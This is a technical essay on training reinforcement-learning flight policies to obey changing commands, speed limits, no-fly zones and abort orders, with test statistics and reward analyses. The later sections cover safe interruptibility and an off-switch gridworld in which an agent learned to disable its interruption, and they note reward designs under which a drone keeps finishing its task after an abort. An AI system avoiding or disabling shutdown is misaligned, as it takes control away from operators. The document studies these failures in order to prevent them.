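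**Combinations.** *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that if a designer draws forward speed and turning rate independently, the robot gets commands that are high in both as often as commands that are high in only one. Many of these are impossible to carry out. The limit for a running robot is roughly

*v*ω = μ*g*

where *v* is its speed, ω its turning rate in radians per second, μ the friction coefficient and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With μ = 0.8, the robot can turn at 3.9 radians per second when moving at 2 m/s, but at only 0.8 when moving at 10 m/s. If the designer drew speeds up to 10 m/s and turning rates up to 4 radians per second independently, nearly half of the combinations would exceed the limit. An aircraft has a similar limit, set by its available sideways acceleration instead of friction.

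*Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* treats speed and turning rate as a pair, and widens the range of pairs as the robot improves. Restricting the combinations of command and terrain has its own risk. In *PROOF*, the robot's forward command on beams and stairs is always between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s. The robot practises stopping elsewhere but is never commanded to stop on a beam, so the policy can learn to keep walking whenever it is on one, regardless of the command.

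Commands can also interfere with each other. Bernini and colleagues' controllers sometimes produced brief spikes in rotation because an error on one axis affected the control of another. A controller trained only to roll, with conventional controllers handling the other axes, produced almost no spikes. Testing commands one at a time could miss this fault.

Too much variety in a robot's physical properties can teach a policy to ignore commands. For the two-legged robot, random changes to these properties were introduced gradually. When training started with the full range, the policy tended to avoid falling by standing still, whatever speed it was told to walk.

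### What 54 successful laps can prove

However a designer varies the commands, flight tests have to establish whether the policy obeys. Wang and colleagues' racing drone flew 54 laps of unseen tracks without a failure. If *p* is the chance of failure on each lap and the laps are independent, the chance of 54 successes is (1 − *p*)^54. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

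*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/54) ≈ 5.4%

The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of one lap in 20. One failure among the 54 laps would have raised the upper bound to about 8.5%.

The drone flew nine laps on each of six tracks, so the laps were not really independent. If each track counts as one trial, the 95% upper bound on the share of tracks that the policy fails is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. Even this bound assumes the six tracks were a random sample of those the drone will fly. When Green and colleagues tested the same method on their own set of tracks, it failed far more than 39% of the time.

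Aviation rules for large airplanes require much lower failure rates. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the acceptable average probability of a failure per flight hour, based on how much harm the failure would do. The last column below shows how long one aircraft would have to fly, day and night without a failure, to establish each rate with 95% confidence.

| Severity | Example of the harm | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure-free flying needed |
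|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion | 340,000 years |

At about 5 seconds per lap, 54 laps take four and a half minutes, which gives an upper bound of 40 failures per hour, or 40 billion times the limit for catastrophic failures. The rules that set this limit do not apply to small racing drones, whose crashes rarely endanger anyone, but the comparison matters for anyone who hopes to fly an airliner with a similar policy.

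A simulator could produce enough flying time. If each step represented a fiftieth of a second, about 250 graphics cards running at the speed of Green and colleagues' training could simulate 3 billion flight hours in a year. But the simulator would have to match the real aircraft closely enough to reproduce failures that happen once in a billion hours. Bøhn and colleagues' simulator had noticeable errors even in ordinary flight.

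Manufacturers do not establish such low rates through flight testing alone. The FAA says that numerical analysis by itself is generally insufficient, and that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Designers therefore add backups, so that a catastrophe normally requires several independent failures. Suppose that once in 100 flight hours a policy issues a command that would break a safety limit, and that a separate monitor fails to block one in 10 million such commands. The aircraft would then break the limit about once in a billion hours, a rate too low for any realistic test of the policy alone to establish. This calculation is valid only if the two fail independently, and a faulty position sensor that feeds both could make them fail together.

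### Commands outside the tested range

Suppose a policy carries out 99.9% of commands from its training range, and 1% of the commands in service fall outside that range. If it carries out all the commands outside the range, its overall failure rate is about 0.1%. If it carries out none of them, the rate is about 1.1%, eleven times as high. Testing more commands from within the range would not show which rate is right.

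For commands outside the training range, the policy's output depends on how the network happens to extend what it learned, and no reward corrected it there. Success may fall gradually, as it did for Han and colleagues' drone, or suddenly, as it did for Wang and colleagues', and training gives no direct reason to expect either. An operator can have the autopilot refuse or reduce commands beyond the tested range, or the designer can extend both the training and the tests to cover them.

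Engineers should also report test results separately for different parts of the range. Suppose an engineer divides new waypoints into 10 distances, 5 aircraft speeds and 4 directions, for 200 combinations. A policy could succeed in 98% of flights overall and still fail every time in four of those combinations. If it completes 59 flights in one combination without a failure, its failure rate there is below 5% with 95% confidence. Testing all 200 combinations this way takes 11,800 flights, which is practical in a simulator but hardly practical with a real drone.

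Even a grid can miss a narrow problem area, such as the one stopping distance at which Wu and colleagues' simulated drone hit the frame. The adversary from regret-based training can search for commands that the policy fails but another controller can carry out. Each one it finds reveals a definite fault to fix. If it finds none, engineers still cannot calculate a failure rate from the search, because the adversary does not sample commands at random.

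## Speed limits and no-fly zones set during flight

Green and colleagues' generalist policy can follow new gate positions, but it has no input for a speed limit. Any tendency to limit its speed comes from training, and an operator cannot adjust it in flight.

Wu and colleagues' reward for flying through narrow gaps included a soft speed limit of 4 m/s. To compare limits, they also trained separate policies with limits of 3 and 5 m/s, and one with no limit, which reached about 6.5 m/s. Policies that received exact positions succeeded about equally often at every speed, but policies that used a camera did worse as speed rose, both in simulation and on a physical drone that received simulated images. An operator might therefore want a lower limit when the camera's view is poor, but could get one only by loading a different network.

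### A penalty, a constraint and an input

The simplest way to teach a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training maximises

*r* − λ*c*

where *c* is the cost of breaking the limit and λ is its weight. This sets a price for speeding, which a policy may find worth paying. Suppose a drone earns *v* points per second for flying at *v* m/s, and the cost above 4 m/s is (*v* − 4)². The best speed is then 4 + 1/(2λ), which is 4.5 m/s if λ is 1 and 4.1 m/s if λ is 5.

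A constraint lets the designer choose the permitted average cost *d* directly:

maximise E[*r*] subject to E[*c*] ≤ *d*

where *r* and *c* now stand for totals over an episode. A common method raises λ during training whenever the average cost is above *d* and lowers it whenever the cost is below. The result can still miss the target. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a standard method trained with a permitted cost of 5 met that limit in five of six simulated velocity tasks and in none of 16 navigation tasks. Lowering the limit from 25 to 5 did reduce the average cost in all 22.

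Only the training program uses λ and *d*. To make the limit adjustable in flight, the designer has to supply it as an input and train one policy, π(*a* | *s*, *d*), to satisfy the constraint for many values of *d*.

Even then, *d* usually isn't the number an operator wants to change. If the cost is 1 point for each step above 10 m/s, raising *d* from 5 to 20 lets the drone spend more time above 10 m/s. To lower the limit to 8 m/s, an operator needs a policy that takes the speed limit as an input, π(*a* | *s*, *v*_max), and was trained with a cost that depends on *v*_max.

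### Why an average limit permits crossings

A constraint on average cost applies to all flights together. If entering a closed zone costs 1 point and *d* is 0.01, a policy that enters the zone on one flight in 100 satisfies the constraint exactly. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that even the best possible policy can do this, so better training would not necessarily prevent it.

With a suitable cost, the average can at least limit the chance of a crossing. Let *N* be the number of steps that the drone spends inside the zone during a flight. Every flight with a crossing has an *N* of at least 1, so

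P(crossing) ≤ E[*N*]

and keeping E[*N*] below δ keeps the chance of a crossing below δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an equivalent condition and shows that it weakens slightly when later costs count for less. The condition can be much stricter than necessary. If each crossing lasts 25 steps and δ is 1%, the drone may cross on only one flight in 2,500.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for setting *d* to zero when a violation would be an accident. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if crossings essentially never happen. But engineers can only estimate that average from a finite number of flights, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and rare crossings could still happen even if the estimate is zero. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026)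 instead converts the remaining budget into a limit on each action and corrects the policy's actions as it runs, a form of enforcement from outside the policy.

### A thrust setting for the pilot

In *User-Conditioned Neural Control Policies for Mobile Robotics* (2022), the drone-racing researchers Bauersfeld, Kaufmann and Scaramuzza trained a policy that let a pilot set a quadrotor's maximum thrust-to-weight ratio, the most thrust it may use divided by its weight. A drone needs a ratio of 1 to hover, and this one could reach 4.5. During training, the policy received the limit as an input and lost reward for commanding thrust above it, with a penalty that grew exponentially with the excess.

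The researchers compared several ways of supplying the setting, ζ. The simplest adds it to the observation. In the first layer, this shifts each unit's sum by an amount that depends on ζ but not on what the drone is doing. The alternative, feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), rescales the outputs *h* of a middle layer:

*h*′ = γ₁(ζ)·*h* + γ₂(ζ)

Training determines γ₁ and γ₂. If a unit's output is 0.8 and the setting gives it a γ₁ of 0.5 and a γ₂ of 0.1, the next layer receives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.5. The setting can therefore directly change how strongly a unit responds to the drone's situation. An ordinary network can also learn such interactions, but it must build them from additions and nonlinear units.

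The table compares three designs on the simulated Split-S track with policies each trained for a single setting in the range 1.6 to 4.5.

| How the setting enters the network | Average increase in lap time | Largest increase | Completes a lap at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra input | 2.63% | 3.52% | No |
| Modulation | 2.80% | 3.64% | Yes |
| Both | 0.54% | 1.62% | Yes |

Modulation alone gave no advantage in lap time, but it prevented the crash at the lowest setting. The figures come from the best of three training runs. When the researchers averaged three runs in another test, the combined design was 2.09% slower at its best network size, so its advantage over a simple extra input may be smaller than it appears in the table.

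On the real Split-S track, the combined design was 1.91% slower than the single-setting policies, compared with 4.52% for the extra input. The next table shows the combined design's real laps of a Figure 8 track. The last column gives the greatest sideways acceleration each setting allows in level flight, *g*√(*k*² − 1), where *k* is the ratio.

| Thrust-to-weight setting | Real lap time | Greatest level acceleration |
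|---|---|---|
| 4.50 | 2.93 s | 43 m/s² |
| 3.60 | 3.10 s | 34 m/s² |
| 2.70 | 3.50 s | 25 m/s² |
| 1.80 | 4.59 s | 15 m/s² |
| 1.45 | 5.44 s | 10 m/s² |
| 1.13 | 6.52 s | 5 m/s² |

This is good evidence that a learned policy can use an adjustable limit on real hardware. The two lowest settings are below the range used on Split-S, but the Figure 8 policy may have been trained on a wider range, so they are weak evidence about how a policy handles values it wasn't trained on.

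Lap times do not show whether the drone kept within the setting, since a policy that always used slightly too much thrust would also slow down as the setting fell. Ordinary software could enforce the setting by clipping the policy's thrust command. Clipping would work better with this policy than with an ordinary racing policy, which would enter turns too fast for the reduced thrust.

A thrust limit also does not cap speed, because a drone with little thrust can still build up speed on a long straight. Lowering the limit suddenly can be dangerous, because the drone needs thrust to brake. From 60 km/h, the top speed in these experiments, it could stop in about 3 metres at a setting of 4.5 but would need about 11 metres at 1.6, ignoring air resistance. A policy that had always flown at 1.6 would rarely have reached that speed so close to a turn, so separate laps at each setting do not test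 a sudden reduction.

Bauersfeld and colleagues also trained a policy to point the drone's camera in a direction chosen by the pilot, measured relative to the next gate. The camera stayed close to the requested direction in simulation and on the real drone, with no visible loss of speed. A policy trained only to look at the next gate had no input for the request and made large errors whenever the pilot wanted another direction.

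### Limits given only at test time

A designer cannot train a policy on every possible limit, so it matters how well the policy handles values between or beyond those it trained on. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this with simulated robots, including drones, in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In their Drone-Run task, the drone earned reward for flying fast between two boundaries and incurred a cost for crossing them or exceeding a fixed speed. The operator set the permitted total cost, which controlled how much the drone could break these limits but did not change the limits themselves.

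Their method has two stages:

1. Simulated flights take place at only a few settings. From these, the algorithm learns to estimate future reward and future cost at any setting *d*. Like Schaul and colleagues' method, it multiplies two lists of numbers, one for the state and action and one for the setting.
2. For each of many settings, the algorithm uses the estimates to calculate which actions bring the most reward within the permitted cost. It then trains the policy to reproduce those actions.

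The second stage can therefore train the policy for a setting that was never used in a simulated flight. In the experiments, the simulated flights used settings of 20, 40 and 60, and the tests covered every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70. The table shows how far, on average, the drones exceeded the permitted cost.

| Method | Drone-Run | Drone-Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues' method | 0.23 | 0.32 |
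| Setting as an extra input, SAC | 8.66 | 13.24 |
| Setting as an extra input, DDPG | 11.33 | 19.62 |
| Blend of single-setting policies, PPO | 9.46 | 0.45 |
| Blend of single-setting policies, TRPO | 47.97 | 6.55 |

An extra input worked much better in Bauersfeld and colleagues' racing experiments, where training covered the whole range of settings. A network trained on only three values has little information about how its behaviour should change between them. The blended PPO policies stayed near the permitted cost in Drone-Circle, but earned 393 points, compared with 631 for Yao and colleagues' method.

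Ten of the 13 test settings were new, and four of those were outside the training range of 20 to 60. Yao and colleagues report only one average for all ten, an excess of 0.33 in Drone-Run. Of the four settings outside the range, 10 and 15 are difficult, while 65 and 70 are easy because a policy can satisfy them by flying as it would at 60. Even if the entire excess came from 10 and 15, the average for those two would be only about 1.7, so the policy seems to have handled somewhat tighter limits than it was trained on. Their mathematical bound on the excess applies only to settings within a chosen interval that the training settings divide evenly.

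Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, changed the surroundings as well as the permitted cost. Their policy receives a record of its earlier attempts, including the costs, and can improve over several episodes without retraining. Hazards and goals were mostly near the centre of the map in training but mostly near the edges in the tests, outside the training distribution. The policy's highest cost in any episode followed the permitted cost closely, and nearly all episodes stayed within it. In other tests, simulated robots had to handle target speeds between those used in training, which is an easier problem.

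These robots could not detect the hazards from a distance and located them by running into them. An aircraft cannot learn the position of a no-fly zone that way. The results show that a policy can adjust how much risk it takes according to a number supplied at test time, but they give little evidence about whether it can avoid a zone that an operator has just drawn.

Related methods, which learn from recorded behaviour, tend to have the most trouble with tight limits. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a policy whose safety limit can be changed after training. When *GAS* (2026) tested it on more complex tasks, it broke tight limits and was too cautious under loose ones. *SaFormer* (2023) reports that its policy for a simulated running robot met 11 of 12 limits within the range of its data. It failed only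 at the tightest limit for a dataset of 202 recordings, while the other datasets had more than 1,000 each. Failures under tight limits matter for aircraft because an operator who changes a limit in an emergency will probably tighten it.

In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) train several policies with different balances of reward and cost, instead of relying on one policy to respond to the limit. At each step, the software picks the policy with the highest expected reward among those expected to stay within the current limit. The choice is easy to inspect, but it depends on learned estimates of future cost.

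### Describing a no-fly zone to a policy

A speed limit is one number, whereas no-fly zones vary in number, size and shape. A drone's camera can detect a wall but not a no-fly zone, so information about the zones has to come from outside. Designers have tried three formats for this information.

*UAV Path Planning using Global and Local Map Information* (2020) uses a map that divides the area into square cells. One layer marks the cells that are either closed to flight or blocked by obstacles, and another marks the obstacles alone. An operator can add any number of zones of any shape without changing the size of the input. However, the map requires a lot of data, with 40,000 numbers per layer for an area 2 kilometres across with 10-metre cells. It also cannot show a boundary more precisely than the cell size allows.

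In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026), the simulated aircraft receives its distances to the edges of the permitted region. This takes only a few numbers, and an operator could in principle shrink the region by supplying shorter distances. But distances to the outer edges cannot describe a closed zone in the middle. If the edges never move in training, the distances only indicate the aircraft's position, and nothing in training teaches the policy to treat them as an adjustable limit. The simulator also stops the aircraft at the boundary, so it is unclear from these flights whether the policy would stay inside on its own.

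*Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Theile, Zapata Rodriguez et al., 2025) represents no-fly zones as a list of rectangles, each described by 13 numbers. Twelve locate two opposite corners relative to the map and the aircraft, and one gives the area, so twenty zones need only 260 numbers. An attention mechanism weights each rectangle's features by their relevance to the aircraft's present situation and adds them up. The order of the list therefore makes no difference, and an extra zone adds one more term to the sum. Each rectangle's sides must be parallel to the map's edges, so a diagonal corridor would need many small rectangles.

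In a simulation by Theile and colleagues, a fixed-wing aircraft had to photograph target areas while avoiding up to 20 no-fly zones. A separate network first learned which flight paths were feasible, and the main policy then learned to choose among them. After training on randomly generated maps, the policy completed new random maps, though less often as the maps grew larger, and the two hand-drawn maps shown in the paper. The zones were in different places each time, so the policy was clearly using the list of zones.

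However, the feasibility network is approximate and does not guarantee that the aircraft stays out of the zones. When the aircraft entered one, the simulator returned it to its position before the violation and subtracted some reward. A real aircraft cannot be reset this way, so completing a map in simulation is weaker evidence than a flight without violations.

The zones also stayed fixed during each flight. The policy chooses a new path every 5 seconds, and the aircraft flies at 20 m/s. If an operator added a zone just after the policy chose a path, the aircraft could fly almost 100 metres before the policy used the updated list of zones. To avoid this delay, the software would have to interrupt the current path and request another immediately.

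In *Time-optimal Flight in Cluttered Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a simulated quadrotor trained in 100 environments and then flew through new ones with obstacles instead of no-fly zones. It never crashed when the obstacles were at least 3 metres apart, but crashed on 33% of flights when they were 1 to 3 metres apart. An operator who adds several no-fly zones close together can create the same difficulty, even if each zone is easy to avoid alone.

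*A deep reinforcement learning approach to assess the low-altitude airspace capacity* (2023) first trained a drone without restricted zones, then continued training with zones and a reward for avoiding them. This is a reasonable way to build a skill, but an operator cannot retrain the policy in the few seconds before the drone reaches a newly closed area.

### When a limit and a waypoint conflict

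An operator may close an area that contains the drone's current waypoint. The drone then cannot obey both commands, because it would have to enter the closed area to reach the waypoint. Training does not determine which command the policy will follow unless it included such conflicts. Theile and colleagues' simulator cuts the no-fly zones out of the target areas, so the conflict never arises. In *Learning to Recharge* (2023), targets can lie inside no-fly zones, but the drone only has to bring them into its camera's view, which it may be able to do from outside the zones.

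If the objective is a sum of rewards and penalties, their sizes determine the ranking. Conrad and colleagues' reward includes points for progress, a bonus for arrival and a penalty at the boundary. Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s and takes 50 steps a second. It earns 0.1 points per metre of progress and 10 for arriving, and loses 0.5 for every step inside a closed zone.

| Waypoint's distance inside the zone | Gained by entering | Lost by entering | More rewarding choice |
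|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 10.3 | 7.5 | Enter |
| 10 m | 11 | 25 | Stay out |

Under the same reward, reaching the waypoint earns more than obeying the limit in one case but less in the other, which the designer probably did not intend. A large penalty for the first step inside the zone would make staying out more rewarding in both cases. But very large penalties can make the controller behave worse in other ways, as happened when Gong and colleagues' aircraft learned to avoid its commanded speed and direction.

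A less obvious weakness of a constraint on average cost is that it allows violations to be concentrated in the few flights where a zone conflicts with a waypoint. Suppose each flight that enters a zone incurs a cost of 1, the limit *d* is 0.01, and 1% of flights have a waypoint inside a zone. The policy can enter the zone on all of those flights and still satisfy the constraint. Training strongly favors this behavior, because those are the flights where a violation earns the most reward. A tester who looked only at the average would conclude that the policy avoided the zones, although it entered one whenever a waypoint was inside.

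To rank the limit first, training should look for the policy with the highest reward among those that violate the limit as little as possible in each situation. The drone cannot always avoid a violation, since an operator may draw a no-fly zone around it, or so close that it cannot turn in time. The objective then has to specify whether the drone should leave by the shortest route or continue to the far side.

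The designer must also decide what counts as success when the drone cannot reach the waypoint. The drone could wait at the nearest permitted point, for example, or go on to the next waypoint. If waiting earns nothing and each step slightly reduces the reward, the policy has an incentive to end the episode some other way, perhaps by crashing if the penalty for that is small. Training must include enough of these conflicts for the policy to learn the intended choice, with zones and waypoints drawn independently so that they sometimes overlap.

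## Abort commands, which cost the policy reward

An abort command is an instruction to give up the task. Unlike a new waypoint, it removes the policy's target without providing another. Hovering, climbing away or flying home would always have lost reward during training if the policy was rewarded only for progress and completion.

### Three reasons why an abort can fail

The policy may have no input for the abort command. *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (Shankar, Prachand and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to land a quadrotor on a platform that rises and falls like a ship's deck. Its 17 inputs give the drone's position, velocity and attitude relative to the deck, the direction of gravity and the previous action, so none of them could carry an abort command.

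The aircraft may also be unable to abort. Shankar and colleagues' software cuts the motors once the landing gear is within 7 centimetres of the deck, because a drone still producing thrust can slide or tip when the deck moves. The drone then falls for about 0.2 seconds, and no controller could carry out an abort command that arrived during the fall.

Finally, training may have rewarded finishing the task more than stopping. In that case, the drone keeps flying competently even though the policy receives the abort command and the aircraft could stop.

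If the policy receives the abort command as an input but still completes its task, and a conventional controller can stop safely from the same state, the fault is probably in the training.

### A reward that switches with the command

Suppose finishing a course earns 10 points and hovering safely earns 2. The policy has an input that changes from 0 to 1 when the operator orders an abort. If the reward does not change with it, finishing still earns more, and the policy gains nothing by using the input. Raising the hovering reward above 10 points does not help, because the policy would then earn more by hovering even when no abort is ordered.

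| Reward for hovering | Reward for finishing after an abort | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at any time | 10 | Finishing every flight |
| 12 at any time | 10 | Hovering on every flight |
| 2 at any time | 0 | Finishing unless there is an abort |

The designer has to remove the reward for finishing the course after an abort command, as well as add one for hovering. If finishing still earned 10 after the command and hovering earned 12, the drone could collect both by finishing the course before hovering.

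Even if the reward switches correctly when an abort is issued, the incentive to obey can be weak. If 10% of training episodes contain an abort, a policy that always finishes averages 9 points, while one that also obeys aborts averages 9.2. Training that ends slightly below the best possible score could produce either policy, as with other rare commands. If hovering after an abort earns 10 points, the obedient policy averages 10, and the gap grows from 0.2 points to 1.

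Abort commands should come at random moments in training. If they always came at the third gate, the policy could learn to stop there whether or not it received the command. Many flights should therefore pass the same places at the same speeds without an abort.

The abort input also has to stay on. If the signal lasted for one step, a policy without memory would respond to it for a fiftieth of a second and then resume the race. Ordinary software can hold the input at 1 until the operator cancels the abort.

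Training must also define a safe end state. For a quadrotor, this might mean staying below 0.2 m/s and at least a metre from any obstacle for two seconds. The reward should not require an immediate stop, because a drone flying at 15 m/s two metres from a gate is safer going through it and braking on the other side. Discounting already discourages long delays. With a discount of 0.99 per step and 50 steps a second, the reward for reaching a hover is worth 39% less if the drone reaches it one second later.

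A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so an abort might end with it circling at a safe height. After an engine failure, it cannot hold that height. The control system in *Multi-level Adaptation for Automatic Landing with Engine Failure under Turbulent Weather* (2022) checks which nearby landing sites a simulated aircraft can still reach and chooses the best one. A policy trained to abort would need examples of such cases, or a planner that supplies the landing site.

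### Learned retreats and go-arounds

A go-around is an abandoned landing followed by a climb and usually another attempt. The closest examples with learned controllers come from drones landing on moving decks. In *WaveLander*, Li, Sit and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that controls only a drone's vertical speed, using its height, its vertical velocity, the deck's tilt and how fast that tilt is changing. A conventional controller handles everything else.

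Their reward for descending changes sign when the drone is close to a badly tilted deck:

reward = −10 · *ḣ* · α

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which height increases, so it is negative during a descent. The multiplier α depends on height and tilt. The policy earns reward for descending when α is positive and for climbing when α is negative. These values follow from the published settings.

| Height above deck | Deck tilt | α | Rewarded direction |
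|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 8.6° | 0.9 | Down |
| 0.3 m | 2.9° | 1.0 | Down |
| 0.3 m | 5.7° | −0.2 | Up |
| 0.3 m | 8.6° | −0.5 | Up |

The multiplier can be negative only below about 76 centimetres, so above that height the drone earns reward for descending no matter how much the deck tilts.

In simulation, the policy learned to hold its height or retreat and then land when the deck was flatter. The researchers tested it on two simulated drones and counted a landing as successful if the tilt at touchdown was at most 5.7 degrees. When the deck could tilt by up to 30 degrees about each axis, the policy succeeded in 66% of landings on one drone and 76% on the other, compared with 33% and 27% for a constant descent. With tilts of up to 60 degrees, the rates were 39% and 30%, compared with 8% and 5%.

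The policy therefore learned when to abandon a descent, but imperfectly. The more violent deck stayed level for shorter periods, and the reward may also have contributed. The separate reward for touching down at a tilt of 8.6 degrees is about a third of that for a level touchdown at the same speed, so landing badly can yield more reward than a long wait. Li and colleagues also describe one representative test at sea. It showed that the system could run on a real drone but did not measure how reliably it abandons a descent.

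Shankar and colleagues used a monitor outside the policy to decide when to abort. Twenty times a second, it checks whether the drone still has room to slow to 0.3 m/s before contact. At a closing speed of 0.8 m/s and the assumed braking of 0.7 m/s², slowing down takes 39 centimetres. If the check fails three times in a row, the monitor overrides all of the policy's outputs, makes the drone climb to a hover and waits four seconds. It then restarts the policy with its memory cleared, so that nothing from the abandoned approach affects the next one.

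| Position measured by | Landings | On 1st descent | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 31 | 24 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Onboard camera | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures imply 30 aborts, and the real drone returned to a hover and later landed after every one. This is good evidence that an aircraft with a learned controller can abort reliably when ordinary software takes over. The aborts do not test whether the policy would follow an abort command, because the policy did not control the drone during the climb.

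The monitor depended on accurate measurements. The camera system's estimate of vertical velocity lagged by about half a second, and all ten aborts in the camera flights came while the drone still had enough room. In eight of them, it would have had enough room for at least another 0.6 seconds. These errors wasted only a little time. In another flight, the velocity estimate failed and stayed at zero throughout the descent, and the drone cut its motors at 0.543 m/s, above the 0.5 m/s limit. The monitor used the same estimate as the policy, so it could not detect the excess speed.

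Other learned emergency manoeuvres also respond to the situation rather than to an operator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Landing Site Selection* (2021) trains a policy to choose a spacecraft's landing site and its path there together, so that it can divert from dangerous terrain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to regaining control of an aircraft. In these tasks, a successful diversion or recovery is the objective, so the policy does not have to give up reward from an earlier objective to perform it.

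### Learning that ignores interruptions

An override that takes control during training can change what the policy learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. Because of these shutdowns, trying to fetch a box earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers still prefer it to fetch boxes.

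Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a second policy imposed on the agent, the field's name for a learning program that acts. The agent's own policy is π, the interruption policy is π_INT, and the actions follow this mixture:

θ · *I*(*s*) · π_INT(*a* | *s*) + (1 − θ · *I*(*s*)) · π(*a* | *s*)

*I*(*s*) is the chance that state *s* calls for an interruption. The factor θ starts below 1 and rises toward 1, so the agent sometimes continues uninterrupted and can learn what happens when it does. A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if the interruptions stopped.

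Two standard algorithms differ in this respect because of how they estimate the value of an action. After an action with reward *r*, each moves its estimate toward a target that includes the value *Q* of the next action *a*′ in the next state *s*′:

Q-learning: *r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Sarsa: *r* + γ · *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best available next action, even if an interruption forces a different one. It is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of what the agent actually does, including the interruptions.

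Orseau and Armstrong give an example with a discount γ of 0.5. An agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, which is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Or it can move to a second state and earn 1 at every step, which is worth 2. But an interruption in the second state forces an action that earns 0. If this happens half the time, moving is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75, where 0.25 is the discounted average reward for the next step and 0.5 is the most that all later steps can add. Sarsa therefore learns to stay, while Q-learning assigns moving a value of 2 and learns to move.

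Sarsa needs only a small change. When an interruption forces an action, the modified version calculates its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy rather than the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version and Q-learning are both safely interruptible if the number of states is finite and the agent explores enough to keep trying every action. They leave open whether all policy-search methods, which include PPO, can be made safely interruptible.

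*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that an algorithm's response to interruptions depends on whether its calculation uses the agent's own choice or the forced action for the next step, not on whether the algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. The modified Sarsa, for example, is on-policy but ignores interruptions. Methods that compare whole policies only by their total reward, such as evolution strategies, adapt to interruptions. A disadvantage of ignoring changes to actions is that the agent will not learn to avoid damaging itself.

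This theory describes how interruptions affect learning. It assumes that an override carries out the abort, so it complements a reward that switches with an abort input, which trains the policy to carry out the abort itself. Orseau and Armstrong note that designers can instead add the override after training. Most flight policies stop learning before take-off, so an abort in service cannot change them. The theory becomes relevant if engineers interrupt training flights or later retrain the policy on records of aborted flights.

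### The off-switch experiment

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested interruption with two learning algorithms in a small simulated warehouse. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 at each step. A cell on the direct route had a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ended, at 100 steps. The agent could disable this interruption first by taking a longer route.

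*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test with language models, reports scores of 42 for the direct route and 38 for the detour when the agent is not interrupted. An interrupted agent ends with about −100, so the direct route averages about 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29. The agent therefore earns far more reward by taking the detour, although the designers wanted it to accept the interruption.

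| Algorithm | Type | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | On-policy | To disable the interruption |
| Rainbow | Off-policy, based on Q-learning | To disregard the interruption |

The the choice of which move to record affected Rainbow's result. When the interruption replaced the agent's move left with a move up into a wall, Leike and colleagues had to record the move up, so that Rainbow would correctly learn that moving into a wall leads nowhere. If they had recorded the move left, Rainbow would have learned that moving left sometimes leaves the agent stuck. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues' docking policies, which came to depend on a monitor, trained on misleading records of this kind, with the policy's chosen action in place of the one carried out.

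Later work has tried changing the reward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes gridworld experiments in which Cullen and colleagues train agents to be neutral about how long an episode lasts. The most neutral policy is equally likely to bring about each possible length, and its usefulness depends on how much it achieves within each length. This removes a reason to prolong an episode, but a neutral agent won't necessarily obey an abort command. A drone operator wants a policy that continues the flight until the command arrives and then ends it promptly.

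### Whether a flight policy can affect its own interruption

An agent can learn to avoid interruptions only if its actions can affect whether they happen or what they do. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways of avoiding them. The agent can move to a situation where interruptions are less restrictive, or it can choose actions that do not trigger them. The warehouse agent could do the first because its world included a way to disable the interruption.

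A racing policy has far less influence. Its inputs contain nothing about the operator or the radio link, and if its training included no aborts, it had no chance to learn to avoid them. If such a drone keeps racing after an abort command, the missing input is enough to explain why.

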